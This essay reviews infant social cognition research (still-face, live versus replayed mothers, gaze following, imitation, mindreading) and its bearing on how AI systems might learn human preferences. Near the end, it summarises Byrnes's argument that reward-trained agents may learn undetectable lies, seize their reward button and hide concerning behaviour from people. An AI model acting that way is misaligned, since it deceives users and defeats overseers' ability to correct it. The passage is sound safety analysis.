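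Their evidence includes "protoconversations", in which two-month-olds and their mothers take turns to make sounds. In one recording, a father and his premature baby, at 32 weeks' gestation, exchanged coos with the timing of adult syllables and phrases. In *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) agree with much of Trevarthen's view, but note that his descriptions came mainly from single cases and small samples. They also report turn-taking in bats, more than a hundred species of birds, and even insects, so turn-taking can't by itself show that the partners are aware of each other's minds. Some of what newborns do is also learned in the womb rather than innate. For example, they recognise stories that their mothers read aloud during pregnancy.

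A motive of this kind would give an infant a great deal of behavioural feedback, but the infant would still need some other way to interpret it.

In her theory of core knowledge, Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants have a few separate innate systems, each for a different kind of thing, such as objects, numbers, places and agents. The object system leads infants to expect that a ball will start rolling only if something touches it, whereas the agent system leads them to expect that people move by themselves and towards goals. To use the agent system, infants have to recognise agents. Beier and Carey (2013) describe several overlapping cues for doing so. An infant can recognise an agent because it resembles a person or animal, or because it reacts to what the infant does.

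György Gergely and Gergely Csibra are more specific about what infants expect of agents. They propose that infants take a "teleological stance", which assumes that agents reach their goals by the most efficient means available. An infant who knows two of the action, the goal and the obstacles can then infer the third. For example, if it sees a woman take a curved path towards some cake but can't see the floor, it can infer that something is in the way. The infant doesn't need to know that she has a mind, because the goal is a state of the world (cake in hand) and not a desire in her head.

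Gergely and Csibra's principle is the kind of prior on the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. It rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which the woman wants to avoid cake and is very bad at avoiding it. But it also rules out weakness of will, as does charity about rationality alone.

Csibra and Gergely later added a theory of communication, "natural pedagogy". It holds that infants innately treat eye contact, baby talk and quick responses as signs that someone is about to teach them something, and that they expect the lesson to be true in general. On this theory, if a mother catches her baby's eye and then smiles at a toy, the baby tends to learn that the toy is good, not just that the mother likes it. This assumption helps with learning about toys, but it could lead a learner to mistake one person's tastes for facts about the world.

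The evidence for natural pedagogy is mixed. In 2008 Csibra and two colleagues reported that nine-month-olds tended to remember what an object looked like if an adult had addressed them first, and where it was if she hadn't. Two later attempts to reproduce this result failed, although the infants looked more at the adult's face when she addressed them.

Michael Tomasello thinks that humans are distinguished by shared intentionality, the ability and desire to attend to something or pursue a goal together. It requires thoughts that contain other thoughts, such as "I understand that you want me to look at this". He believes that humans evolved this ability but that it appears only at 9 to 12 months. An innate trait can appear after birth, as puberty does, but a late start leaves more time for learning. Tomasello's account also includes some learning. As Moll and colleagues explain it, infants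 find out at around eight months that they can use one action as a means to another, and then infer that other people have goals by analogy with themselves.

Tomasello denies that Trevarthen's two-month-olds are doing anything intersubjective because, he says, they don't yet understand that other people have experiences. The disagreement is partly about what "intersubjective" means and partly about whether anything new happens at nine months. Carpenter and colleagues followed infants from 9 to 15 months and found that pointing, following others' attention, and similar skills appeared quickly, developed together, and were all present by 12 months. Terrace and colleagues reply that researchers who start at nine months can't see what came before. They cite a study of infants at five, seven and nine months in which coordinated attention to a person and a toy, accompanied by smiles, increased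 gradually.

Whether sudden or gradual, the change matters for learning preferences. When a mother and baby smile at each other, the baby may learn how she feels about the baby. To learn that she likes cake, the baby has to connect her feeling to a third thing, the cake. Vasudevi Reddy argues that babies make this kind of connection from the start, because a two-month-old who smiles coyly already feels itself to be the object of its mother's attention. Moll and colleagues see little evidence that infants that young consider how others perceive them.

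### The still face

Edward Tronick's still-face procedure provides the best-known evidence that infants expect something of other people. A mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at the baby for a few minutes with a blank face, without speaking or touching, and then resumes playing. According to *Sosiale ferdigheter hos små spedbarn* (Braarud and Stormark, 2008), a Norwegian review of research on infants' social skills, the baby usually tries to get a response at first. When this fails, it looks at her less, smiles less and becomes upset. Researchers have seen this pattern at seven weeks, six months and nine months, and Scientific American describes the procedure as one of the more reliable measures in infant research.

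Trevarthen's explanation is that the baby wanted a partner and has lost one. But a baby could react this way without any idea of a partner. By two months it has smiled at its mother many times, and she has usually smiled back. Psychologists call this a contingency, meaning that one event makes another more likely. If the baby has learned that smiling produces smiles, it should try harder when the smiles stop and then get frustrated, much as a rat presses a lever more vigorously when the food stops coming. Braarud and Stormark note a third possibility, that the baby just finds a frozen face unpleasant, which is a problem for both other explanations.

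Newborns have had much less time to learn what smiling does. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* reports that newborns became distressed when an experimenter faced them with a still expression, and that some kept glancing back at the experimenter even while upset. The paper suggests that newborns may already prefer things that respond to them. On that explanation, the preference is innate rather than learned over months of play.

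Gergely and Watson, the leading contingency theorists, suggest in *Early social-emotional development* (1999) that infants have richly structured innate mechanisms for interpreting social stimulation. This makes it harder to treat contingency learning as the alternative to innateness. One idea in this research is that infants prefer a high but imperfect contingency. A baby's view of its own hand matches its movements exactly and the weather is unaffected by them, while a mother responds often but not always. A baby with this preference would therefore spend its time on people without needing a concept of a person. Trevarthen's supporters interpret the same preference as a desire for someone who is like the baby but is not the baby. Experiments have not yet established which interpretation is right.

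### Live and replayed mothers

Lynne Murray and Trevarthen published a subtler test in 1985. A mother and her baby sat in separate rooms and saw and heard each other over closed-circuit television. The experimenters then showed the baby a recording of its mother from a few minutes earlier. She smiled and talked as warmly as before, but no longer in response to what the baby was doing. Babies aged 6 to 12 weeks looked at the recording less and showed less pleasure than they had with the live mother, and a dislike of frozen faces couldn't explain the difference.

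Boredom or tiredness could explain the babies' weaker response to the recording, since it always came second. Sylvia Hains and Darwin Muir tested this in 1996 with five-month-olds. One group saw their mother live, then recorded, then live again, and a control group saw her live all three times. Looking and smiling declined by the second period in both groups, and didn't recover in the first group when the live mother returned. Philippe Rochat and colleagues then gave each period a fixed length, and found that babies of two, three and four months didn't distinguish live mothers from recorded ones.

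Braarud and Stormark defend Trevarthen by arguing that five-month-olds are too old for the test, because they have moved on from pure face-to-face play. They add that Rochat's team didn't check whether mother and baby were already in conversation before the recording began. If they weren't, there was nothing to disrupt. These are reasonable points, but a theory becomes difficult to refute if it applies only to babies of a certain age who are already engaged.

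The best answer to the critics is a successful replication. In *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999) switched from the live mother to a recording of her and back without any visible break. During the recording, two-month-olds smiled less, looked less and frowned more. When the live mother returned, seven of the ten babies became more positive again, whereas tiredness would have made them less positive.

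Stormark and Braarud ran a longer version in Bergen with thirteen babies aged two to four months. It alternated three live periods with two disrupted ones, and began only once mother and baby were clearly looking at each other. In the second disrupted period the mother, rather than the baby, watched a recording, so the baby saw her live but she was responding to things it had done earlier. The babies preferred looking at their mother to looking elsewhere in all three live periods, but in neither of the disrupted ones.

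A second Bergen study, with 45 mothers and babies, complicates the result. The researchers divided the babies by how much they fidgeted and showed distress. The calmer half behaved like the original thirteen, but the other half showed no preference for their mother even when she was live. Braarud and Stormark conclude that babies must be comfortable to show their abilities. They may be right, but they measured distress over the whole session, including the disrupted periods, so they sorted the babies partly by how they reacted to the disruption being tested.

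Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, avoided the problem of order by varying which condition came first. They also made a much smaller change, keeping the mother responsive but delaying her image and voice by one second. Babies of three and six months noticed the delay, looking at her about 58% of the time when she was live and 42% when she was delayed. They smiled and vocalised about as much in both conditions. The mothers behaved as normal when they saw their babies on a delay.

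A mother whose responses are delayed by one second is still responding to what her baby does. Earlier work by John Watson, which Henning and Striano cite, suggested that infants can connect an action with a result up to three seconds later. So these babies were sensitive to timing as well as to whether their mother responded at all. But they could have learned what timing to expect from at least three months of experience. Terrace and colleagues describe a study where mothers who responded promptly to their baby's sounds at one month had babies who responded more promptly at two months. The babies' promptness at one month didn't predict their mothers' at two. This suggests that mothers teach the pattern, although correlations within families can have other causes.

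By about four months, infants clearly notice when someone stops responding to them. The evidence at two months is suggestive but comes from small groups, and not every study agrees. None of these experiments tests whether a baby can tell what its mother wants. They support Trevarthen's proposal that infants take an early interest in responsive partners, but they have little bearing on Spelke's account of agents or on Gergely and Csibra's principle of efficiency.

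Henning and Striano point out that timing can help a learner decide which of another person's actions are responses to its own. This matters to any learner, including a robot. If a woman frowns half a second after a robot brings her salad, the frown is probably about the salad, but if she frowns a minute later, it may be about something else.

### Building the assumptions into machines

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argue that machines need the kind of knowledge that Spelke and others attribute to infants. This "start-up software" would include an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology that represents people as agents with goals and beliefs who choose efficient actions. In the video game Frostbite, for example, the player has to avoid birds. Someone who watches an expert steer around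 the birds can infer, without losing a life, that they are dangerous. Lake and colleagues care mainly about how quickly a machine learns, and they leave open whether infants are born with this knowledge or acquire it early.

While an intuitive psychology is a prior on the planner, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest a prior on the reward function. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), they propose that human values consist roughly of values shared with other mammals, plus what human intelligence and cultural history have added. Neuroscientists such as Jaak Panksepp have studied emotional systems common to mammals, including fear, play and care for the young. A machine could start from these when inferring what people want.

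Sarma and Hay's prior would use knowledge of mammals, rather than an assumption of efficiency, to reject the mirror image, in which a mother wants her children to suffer but is very bad at bringing it about. This requires no theory of her biases. The prior also avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to inferring human goals from evolution's, since it relies on what mammals' brains respond to and not on what would help their genes spread. But mammals in general like food, so the prior would do little to show whether a person wants salad or cake. The machine would still have to learn most of what distinguishes one person's wants from another's.

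### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

All of these proposals help a learner find out what people want, but the learner may then ignore what it knows or use it against them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain where caring about others comes from. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function is innate. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem generate reward when a hungry person eats, for example, and punishment when she is in pain. Byrnes thinks there are probably dozens of these innate drives. Desires, by contrast, are learned. A person comes to want whatever she was thinking of just before a reward, and stops wanting it if the rewards stop.

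Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces much of human social motivation. Its effect depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you enjoy their happiness and dislike their suffering | Approval: you enjoy being liked and admired |
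| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy their suffering and dislike their happiness | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Suppose the counter runs out of cake and the woman is disappointed. Her friend and her rival both see that she wanted cake, but the friend is sorry and the rival is delighted. Their knowledge of her preference may have come from the same innate assumptions or the same lessons, but the friend/enemy setting reverses its effect on what they do.

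So knowing and caring could have different origins. In Byrnes's account, a child can learn what disappointment looks like and what causes it, but can't learn to care about it this way, because a desire with no innate reward behind it would fade. The circuit needs an innate way to detect that the child is thinking about a person. Byrnes suggests that the brain then generalises from simple cases that the genes can specify. For example, evolution can build in a fear of seeing a large spider, but the brain has to extend that fear to knowing that a spider is behind you. Likewise, a child who feels bad when they see a friend cry can come to feel bad when they hear that a distant friend is unhappy.

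This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes describes the neurons involved as hypothesised. He hopes that understanding the circuit would help people design safe AI. Copying it would not necessarily do so, since much of his essay is about how sympathy goes wrong. A person who feels bad when others suffer can help them, but can also look away, or decide that they are enemies or hardly people at all. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to the suffering. Part of his explanation is that the approval reward makes people want others to think them compassionate.

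Even when sympathy works as intended, it responds to how someone seems to feel rather than what she wants. Byrnes says sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, though the desire for approval usually stops them. A helper with only sympathy might know that the woman wanted to keep her resolution to eat salad and still bring her cake because it would cheer her up.

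## The case that social understanding is learned by reward and association

Byrnes's theory needs an innate circuit that detects thoughts about people. Behaviourists think an infant needs only to like faces and to repeat whatever has been rewarded before. They expect ordinary life with a caregiver to then produce behaviour that looks like insight into other minds.

Skinner explained people's interest in one another by conditioned reinforcement. Milk rewards a hungry baby without any training. A mother's face tends to appear just before milk, warmth and dry clothes, so the baby comes to find her face rewarding too, and later her attention and smile. Skinner called these "generalised" reinforcers because they have come before many different rewards. On this account, a child can work hard for its mother's approval without understanding what approval is.

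Jacob Gewirtz, who spent much of his career applying Skinner's ideas to infants, studied social referencing, in which an infant who meets something strange looks at its mother's face before deciding whether to touch it. Many psychologists think the infant wants to know how she feels about the object. In *Acquisition of social referencing via discrimination training in infants* (2012), Martha Peláez, Javier Virués-Ortega and Gewirtz produced the behaviour by training. Eleven infants aged four and five months could reach for an unfamiliar object while their mothers looked either joyful or fearful. Reaching led to something pleasant after a joyful face and something unpleasant after a fearful one. All eleven learned to reach or hold back depending on their mother's expression, and they stopped distinguishing the two faces when the consequences stopped. Gewirtz and Peláez had earlier trained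 older infants with arbitrary gestures, such as a fist held to the nose, which suggests that the training does not depend on faces having an innate meaning.

These infants learned what would happen if they reached. They didn't have to learn whether their mothers liked the object.

### What the view grants as innate

Every serious version of this view accepts that infants are born finding some things rewarding, such as food and comfort, and with a tendency to look at faces and listen to voices. It also accepts that they notice when their own actions make things happen, a sensitivity to contingency that Gergely and Watson studied. Finally, it accepts that infants have general learning mechanisms, which rats and pigeons have too: reinforcement, which makes rewarded actions more frequent; association, which links things that occur together; and habituation, the gradual loss of interest in something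 that doesn't change.

This view denies that infants inherit a concept of an agent, an expectation that agents act efficiently, or an understanding that someone is trying to teach them. Much of its appeal is that it assumes less. Everyone accepts that infants can learn by reinforcement, so if that is enough to explain a social skill, no special mechanism is needed.

Chomsky complained that words like "reinforcement" lose their meaning outside the laboratory. The best answer is to specify the reward and what the infant learns, then test whether the infant learns it.

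### Training babies to vocalise

In *Social conditioning of vocalizations in the infant* (1959), Rheingold, Gewirtz and Ross tested whether social responses could reinforce the sounds made by three-month-olds living in an institution. For two days an experimenter leaned over each baby's crib with an expressionless face and counted the sounds it made. For the next two days she answered each sound at once with a smile, clucking noises and a light touch on the belly. The babies became more vocal, then quieter again when she went back to the blank face for the last two days, as they should if her responses were reinforcing the sounds.

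But a friendly adult might make a baby more talkative whatever the baby has just done. In reinforcement, the adult's smile makes the baby more likely to repeat the sound that came before it. If the smile only prompts the next sound, the baby may not have learned anything. Rheingold and her colleagues recognised this possibility, but they had no comparison group of babies who received the same attention when they had not just made a sound.

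Kathleen Bloom and Alan Esposito supplied one in *Social conditioning and its proper control procedures* (1975). Babies who received smiles and touches regardless of whether they had made a sound became as vocal as those whose sounds earned a response. Some of the increase in 1959 may also have been a recovery from the first two days, when the adult kept a blank face, which babies find unpleasant.

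So the most famous demonstration of social conditioning in infants probably didn't demonstrate conditioning, but a later experiment with the right control was more successful. In *Social interaction shapes babbling* (2003), Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West asked some mothers of eight-month-olds to smile at and touch their babies immediately after each sound. Other mothers followed a schedule copied from the first group, so their babies received as much attention, but it wasn't timed to their sounds. Only the babies in the first group began to babble in more speech-like syllables. Attention of any kind may make babies vocalise more, but well-timed attention changes the kinds of sounds they make.

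### Following a gaze

Gaze following means looking where someone else is looking. It matters for learning preferences because people tend to look at what interests them. A child who sees its mother glance at a cake has a clue to what she wants, provided the child treats the glance as information about her.

Brooks and Meltzoff (2002) contrast two explanations of why infants follow an adult's gaze. The common-sense explanation is that they want to see what the adult is seeing, which requires some understanding that she is attending to something. The leaner explanation is that they respond to a visible movement of her head and eyes.

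Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum defended the lean explanation, proposing that infants discover through many interactions with their caregivers that interesting things tend to be in the direction a head has just turned. To test whether infants could learn this, they trained babies of eight to nine months who didn't follow gaze by themselves. An adult turned to one side, and if the baby looked the same way, an attractive display appeared there. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) judged that the training partly worked.

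In a second experiment, Corkum and Moore found it harder to teach infants the reverse rule, where the display appears on the side the adult has turned away from. If any pairing of cue and reward would do, both rules should have been equally easy to teach. Corkum and Moore concluded that simple learning couldn't fully explain how a head turn comes to mean something to an infant.

Defenders of the learning account dispute this. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) argue in *Gaze following* that Corkum and Moore's screening was weak, so some of the babies may already have known how to follow gaze. They also note that infants' eyes tend to drift in the direction of a movement they have just seen, which makes the normal rule easier to learn. Both points are fair, but the second implies that a small innate bias towards the right answer may help learning begin, which Triesch and colleagues accept.

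### A simulated infant

Triesch and colleagues also built a computer model to test which ingredients are enough for gaze following to appear. They call these the Basic Set: certain perceptual skills and preferences, learning from reward, habituation, and a caregiver who tends to look at things the infant will find interesting. They argue that all of these are in place by about three months, before infants follow gaze reliably.

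In the model, a simulated infant and caregiver face each other, surrounded by ten places. One place holds an interesting target, which moves from time to time. When it moves, the caregiver turns to look at its new place 75% of the time, and otherwise at another place chosen at random. She never responds to the infant.

The infant receives a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver, 1 for looking at the target and 0 for looking at an empty place. These rewards shrink as it keeps looking at the same thing and recover while it looks elsewhere. Every quarter of a second it decides whether to look away and, if so, where to look next. It can tell which way the caregiver's head is turned only while it is looking at her.

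For each situation s and action a, the infant keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to come. After acting, it receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, in which it takes action a′. It then calculates how far the result differed from its estimate:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds αδ to the old estimate. Here γ is the discount factor, which they set to 0.8, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.0025. A glance that turns out better than expected has a positive δ, so its estimate rises a little. The infant then chooses actions with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), after rescaling the estimates. The temperature τ sets how random its choices are. This is the noisily rational rule again, with 1/τ in place of β, but here it describes how the learner acts and not what the learner assumes about anyone else.

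A simpler case with invented numbers shows why the baby learns to follow the caregiver's gaze. Suppose that looking where the caregiver looks shows the baby something interesting 60% of the time, and looking elsewhere does so 10% of the time. An interesting sight gives a reward of 1, the baby ignores later rewards, and each glance moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. Both estimates start at 0, so the first successful glance raises the estimate for following to 0.1. After ten glances of each kind, the estimates will average about 0.39 for following and 0.07 for looking elsewhere. If the baby has only these two options and a temperature of 0.1, it will then follow about 96% of the time. The baby only has to follow the caregiver's gaze by accident often enough to learn that doing so is more rewarding.

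The full model learned in two stages. The infant first learned to keep returning its gaze to the caregiver, and then slowly learned to look from her to wherever she was looking. Several changes to the settings slowed or prevented this:

| Change to the model | What happened to gaze following |
|---|---|
| The caregiver looks at the target only 25% of the time | It remained very poor |
| The infant gets no reward from the target | It didn't appear |
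| The infant finds the caregiver's face unpleasant | It hardly appeared |
| The infant finds the caregiver's face far more rewarding than the target | It came much later |
| The infant doesn't habituate | It appeared, but very slowly |

Triesch and colleagues compare the third case to autism and the fourth to Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes children unusually drawn to faces. In the third case, the infant spent 1% of its time looking at the caregiver, against 49% in the standard model. It still slowly learned which way to look after a head turn, but it rarely used what it had learned because it had to look at an unpleasant face first. They suggest this might explain an earlier finding that some autistic children can follow a gaze when asked but seldom do so spontaneously. The comparison is speculative, and they say it isn't meant as a full model of either condition.

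A simulation can show that a set of ingredients is enough, but not that infants use them. The model also simplifies the task by giving each head position only one matching place. It leaves out spatial relations and the way a moving head automatically draws attention, and Triesch and colleagues agreed in their reply to Moore's commentary that these were important limitations.

Nagai, Asada and Hosoda trained a robot to follow gaze by reinforcement, and it learned to follow sideways looks before up-and-down ones. Other researchers predicted the same order in infants, and two studies offer some support. *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages* reports that 12- and 18-month-olds followed gaze only sideways, while six-month-olds didn't follow it in either direction. *New evidence for learning-based accounts of gaze following* reports a preregistered experiment in which 12-month-olds were also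 more accurate sideways. Rival theories hadn't predicted the difference, but they could accommodate it, because a nod may be harder to read than a turn even for an infant who understands that people see things.

### Predicting sights without attributing sight

The infant in the model learns that the caregiver's head position predicts where an interesting sight will be, but not that the caregiver sees anything. The learning rule uses her head positions only as labels, so the direction they point doesn't matter. A lamp that changed colour according to where the sight was would teach the infant just as well as the caregiver does, if the infant liked looking at the lamp.

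The infant learns to follow its caregiver's gaze because she tends to look at things it likes, without learning what she wants. If she usually looked at things that didn't interest the infant, it should learn to follow her gaze more slowly, as Triesch and colleagues predict for infants whose tastes differ from their caregivers'. This learning relies on the two having similar interests, but the infant needn't represent the assumption that others are like itself.

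A reward learner avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it doesn't try to divide anyone's behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Suppose the robot at the lunch counter receives a reward whenever the woman smiles. It could learn to bring cake on days when she looks tired and salad when she is with her doctor, without estimating which she would rather eat. If she smiles at the cake and regrets eating it an hour later, the robot will keep bringing cake, because it has learned to produce smiles. Whether that serves her depends on how closely her smiles follow her preferences.

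Experiments can't easily distinguish an infant who understands what someone can see from one who has learned an association, because a cue that shows what someone can see usually also predicts whether there is something interesting to look at. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) had an adult turn towards objects with her eyes either open or closed. Infants of 10 and 11 months followed her turn more often when her eyes were open, but nine-month-olds followed it about equally often in both cases. The older infants may have realised that she couldn't see with her eyes shut, or they may have learned that a head with closed eyes seldom points at anything interesting.

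### Does eye contact do something special?

Natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory that infants expect to be taught, predicts that infants will follow someone's gaze when she has first signalled that she is addressing them. The simple learning account doesn't predict this. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested the prediction with videos of a woman who turned to look at one of two toys. Ten six-month-olds first saw her look up into the camera and raise her eyebrows. Another ten saw her keep looking down while a colourful cartoon moved over her head. The infants who had received eye contact tended to look at the toy she turned towards. Those who had seen the cartoon didn't, although they had looked at her head for about 1.5 seconds, almost as long as the 1.6 seconds in the eye-contact group.

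A second experiment kept the cartoon and added a voice saying "Hello". Infants followed the woman's gaze if the voice used the sing-song intonation that adults use with babies, but not if it spoke flatly. Senju and Csibra argued that attention couldn't explain these results and that infants treat the gaze as part of a message to them. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, reported the same pattern among 5- to 7-month-olds in Vanuatu, so it doesn't seem to be limited to European babies.

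Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, proposed that attention might explain why infants follow a person's gaze after eye contact. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos in which a woman did one of several things before turning to a toy, including making eye contact, shivering while looking down, and doing nothing. Infants followed her gaze after the shiver almost as reliably as after eye contact, even though a shiver isn't a communicative signal, and they didn't follow it when she had done nothing. In a later experiment with 94 six-month-olds, infants also followed gaze without communicative signals.

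These results refute the claim that infants follow gaze only when someone addresses them, but they don't show that eye contact works only by attracting attention. Senju and Csibra's cartoon kept infants looking at the woman's head, and they still didn't follow her gaze. Szufnarowska and colleagues reply that the cartoon may have distracted infants, who could have been looking at it rather than at her and then been puzzled when it vanished. They suggest shining a spotlight on her face instead, which would attract attention without being a social signal.

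The learning account also has trouble explaining the video in which she did nothing before turning her head. She turned towards a toy as in the others, so an infant who had learned that head turns predict interesting sights should have followed. Szufnarowska and colleagues answer that a stranger on a screen may not be enough to trigger a habit learned at home. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) combines the two ideas in a reinforcement-learning model, in which communicative signals affect learning by changing the infant's internal state. Senju's co-authorship suggests that the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles imply. A special response to eye contact could be innate and still work by making an infant learn faster from reward.

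### Heyes on imitation and mindreading

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, has taken the learning account furthest. Unlike behaviourists such as Skinner, she agrees that older children and adults represent other people's thoughts, but she denies that they inherit the ability. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that genes give humans a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a bias towards faces and voices, and more powerful versions of learning mechanisms that many animals share. Children then use these to develop abilities such as imitation and mindreading, with help from the people around them.

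Imitation seems hard to explain by reward and association. If you see someone raise an eyebrow, you can raise yours, even though you can't see your own face and can only feel it move. Something must connect the sight of the movement to the feeling of making it. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and Andrew Meltzoff proposed that infants are born with a code that represents both.

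Heyes argues that experience links the sight of a movement to the feeling of making it, one movement at a time. Parents often imitate their babies. When a baby opens its mouth and sees its mother open hers, it feels and sees the movement together, and comes to associate the two. Mirrors and games in which everyone claps at once provide the same pairing. Later the sight alone is enough to prompt the movement, without the baby having to notice that the other person's movement is like its own.

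If experience creates the links between seeing a movement and making it, different experience should create different links, and experiments with adults show that it can. When people watch someone's index finger move, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly active. Experimenters trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, watching an index finger move activated the muscles of the little finger more. Anyone who holds that the links are innate would have to explain why they are so easy to retrain, though retraining adults doesn't show where the original links came from.

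Heyes and Chris Frith extended the argument to mindreading in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), comparing it with reading print. Literate adults read without effort and have a patch of brain specialised for it, yet writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for reading. Adults teach children to read, and Heyes and Frith think they teach them to read minds too. A father who says "she's sad because she thought there was cake left" connects a face, a situation and a word for a state of mind for his child. After enough such conversations, the child can explain behaviour in the same terms.

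Proponents of this view cite a study of five-year-old twins in which differences in the children's environments explained more of the variation in theory-of-mind scores than genes did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because twin studies measure what makes people differ and wouldn't detect an ability that everyone inherits. Having two legs is innate, for example, but almost all the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents.

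If mindreading is taught, people could agree about what others want because their parents taught them similar rules of interpretation. That would explain the agreement that led Armstrong and Mindermann to suppose that humans share unlearned assumptions. But the child has to make sense of its teachers. To learn anything from the remark about the cake, it must connect the word "sad" with a feeling behind the facial expression. Heyes can reply that the child can connect the word with its own sadness, but this again relies on other people being like the child.

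### What the genome can specify

In AI research, Alex Turner has made a related argument. Heyes tries to show that experience can build social concepts, while Turner doubts that genes could refer to them. His essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) assumes that people learn most of their concepts. Each brain learns them in its own way, so the neurons that come to represent "my mother's wishes" will have different locations and connections in different children. Because the genome is fixed before this learning begins, evolution could make children care directly about their mothers' wishes only if genes specified in advance how to locate that concept in each child's brain.

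An engineer who trains a large neural network can't write code that rewards it for thinking about honesty, because she doesn't know which of its billions of numbers will represent honesty after training, but she can reward things that are measurable from outside. Turner thinks that evolution is mostly limited in the same way, and that a person's concepts and values grow out of simple reward signals. Genes can wire a reward to sugar on the tongue, for example, because taste receptors are in a predictable place.

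If the argument works, it counts against any theory in which infants are born caring about other people's preferences as such. It counts less against Spelke's theory, because a detector for self-propelled movement could be in place before learning starts and so needn't point to a learned concept. Evolution could also build in an expectation that things take the shortest route to where they end up, without first locating the concept of a goal. The argument also depends on there being no good shortcut. Byrnes agrees with Turner that learned concepts pose this problem, but he proposes a shortcut, suggesting that the brain generalises from simple cases.

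### The era of experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want to build AI systems on much the same principles. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that systems trained on human writing will run short of new things to learn from it. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor.

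Silver and Sutton want these rewards to change with user feedback rather than stay as programmers set them. They propose a second neural network that decides how much each measurement counts, given what the user has asked for, and adjusts when she shows that she is satisfied or unhappy. They think this would help with safety, because if the system began to pursue the wrong goal, people would show concern and the reward could change before the system did much harm. In their proposal, the system learns from a reward that the user's responses correct, with no built-in theory of what people want.

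Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner, but he objects to the kind of reward they describe. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what the system does and what happens in the world, and not on what the system is thinking. He argues that a system trained on such rewards has no reason to be honest when nobody will find out. If users punish the lies they detect, the system learns to avoid being caught lying, which it can do either by telling the truth or by telling lies that users won't detect.

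One of his examples is an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed. A weak agent might do what people ask so that they press it, but a strong one could take control of the button. Changing the reward when people become concerned doesn't help much, because an agent that can foresee this has a reason to hide whatever would concern them.

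People also learn from reward, and many of them are kind when nobody is watching. Byrnes attributes this to the social drives described earlier, which respond to what a person thinks about as well as what she does. He doesn't claim to know how to write a reward function like that for a machine, but he thinks one probably exists, because some humans, including some very clever and ambitious ones, developed good values.

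## The case that assumptions about people can be acquired

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get by watching what they do. Heyes argues that children aren't born with a theory of mind. Both could be right if children get their assumptions from other kinds of experience. A child knows what it is like to want something, it meets many people before it has to work out what one particular person wants, and people talk to it about what they and others want.

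On this middle view, learning human preferences requires a strong prior about people, but the prior need not be innate. A child can use what it learned about people last year as its prior this year. The view faces a serious problem if learning from one's own case, from many people or from language also requires an unlearned assumption about people.

### The learner's own case

The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem observes only p(R), the behaviour that a planner p produces from a reward function R. A hungry baby that reaches for food feels the hunger as well as the reach, so it has some evidence about its own R that is separate from its behaviour. It can therefore learn something about its own planner, such as that it usually reaches for what it wants and sometimes misses.

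Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis is that infants apply what they have learned about themselves to other people. Meltzoff (2005), in *Imitation and Other Minds*, starts from an innate link between seeing an act and performing it, which he thinks explains why newborns can imitate. Infants then learn from everyday experience which of their feelings accompany which of their acts. For example, an infant straining towards a toy feels an unsatisfied desire along with the effort. When it later sees someone else straining in the same way, it projects the same desire onto them.

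Other researchers dispute whether newborns imitate at all, and Heyes argues that babies learn the link between seeing an act and doing it. The hypothesis could still hold, since a learned link would serve as well as an innate one. The infant's projection from itself to others is harder to explain by learning. From its own experience, an infant can learn how its wants lead to its acts, but not that other people work the same way.

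Meltzoff says infants don't reason their way to this conclusion, because they already perceive the other person as "like me". *Neonatal Imitation* describes a rival account in which the infant doesn't register the likeness, but its own experience of acting lets it see other people's acts as directed at goals. Either way, the infant behaves as if it assumed that others resemble it, and it will misjudge them wherever they don't.

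A related idea in philosophy, simulation theory, says that people understand each other by imagining themselves in the other person's position. The main rival theory says they rely on an unspoken theory of how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that a simulator needs no theory about what makes people tick: "We just do the ticking for them." To predict a chess opponent's move, for example, you look at the board from her side and see what you would do, adjusting if she is clearly a better or worse player than you.

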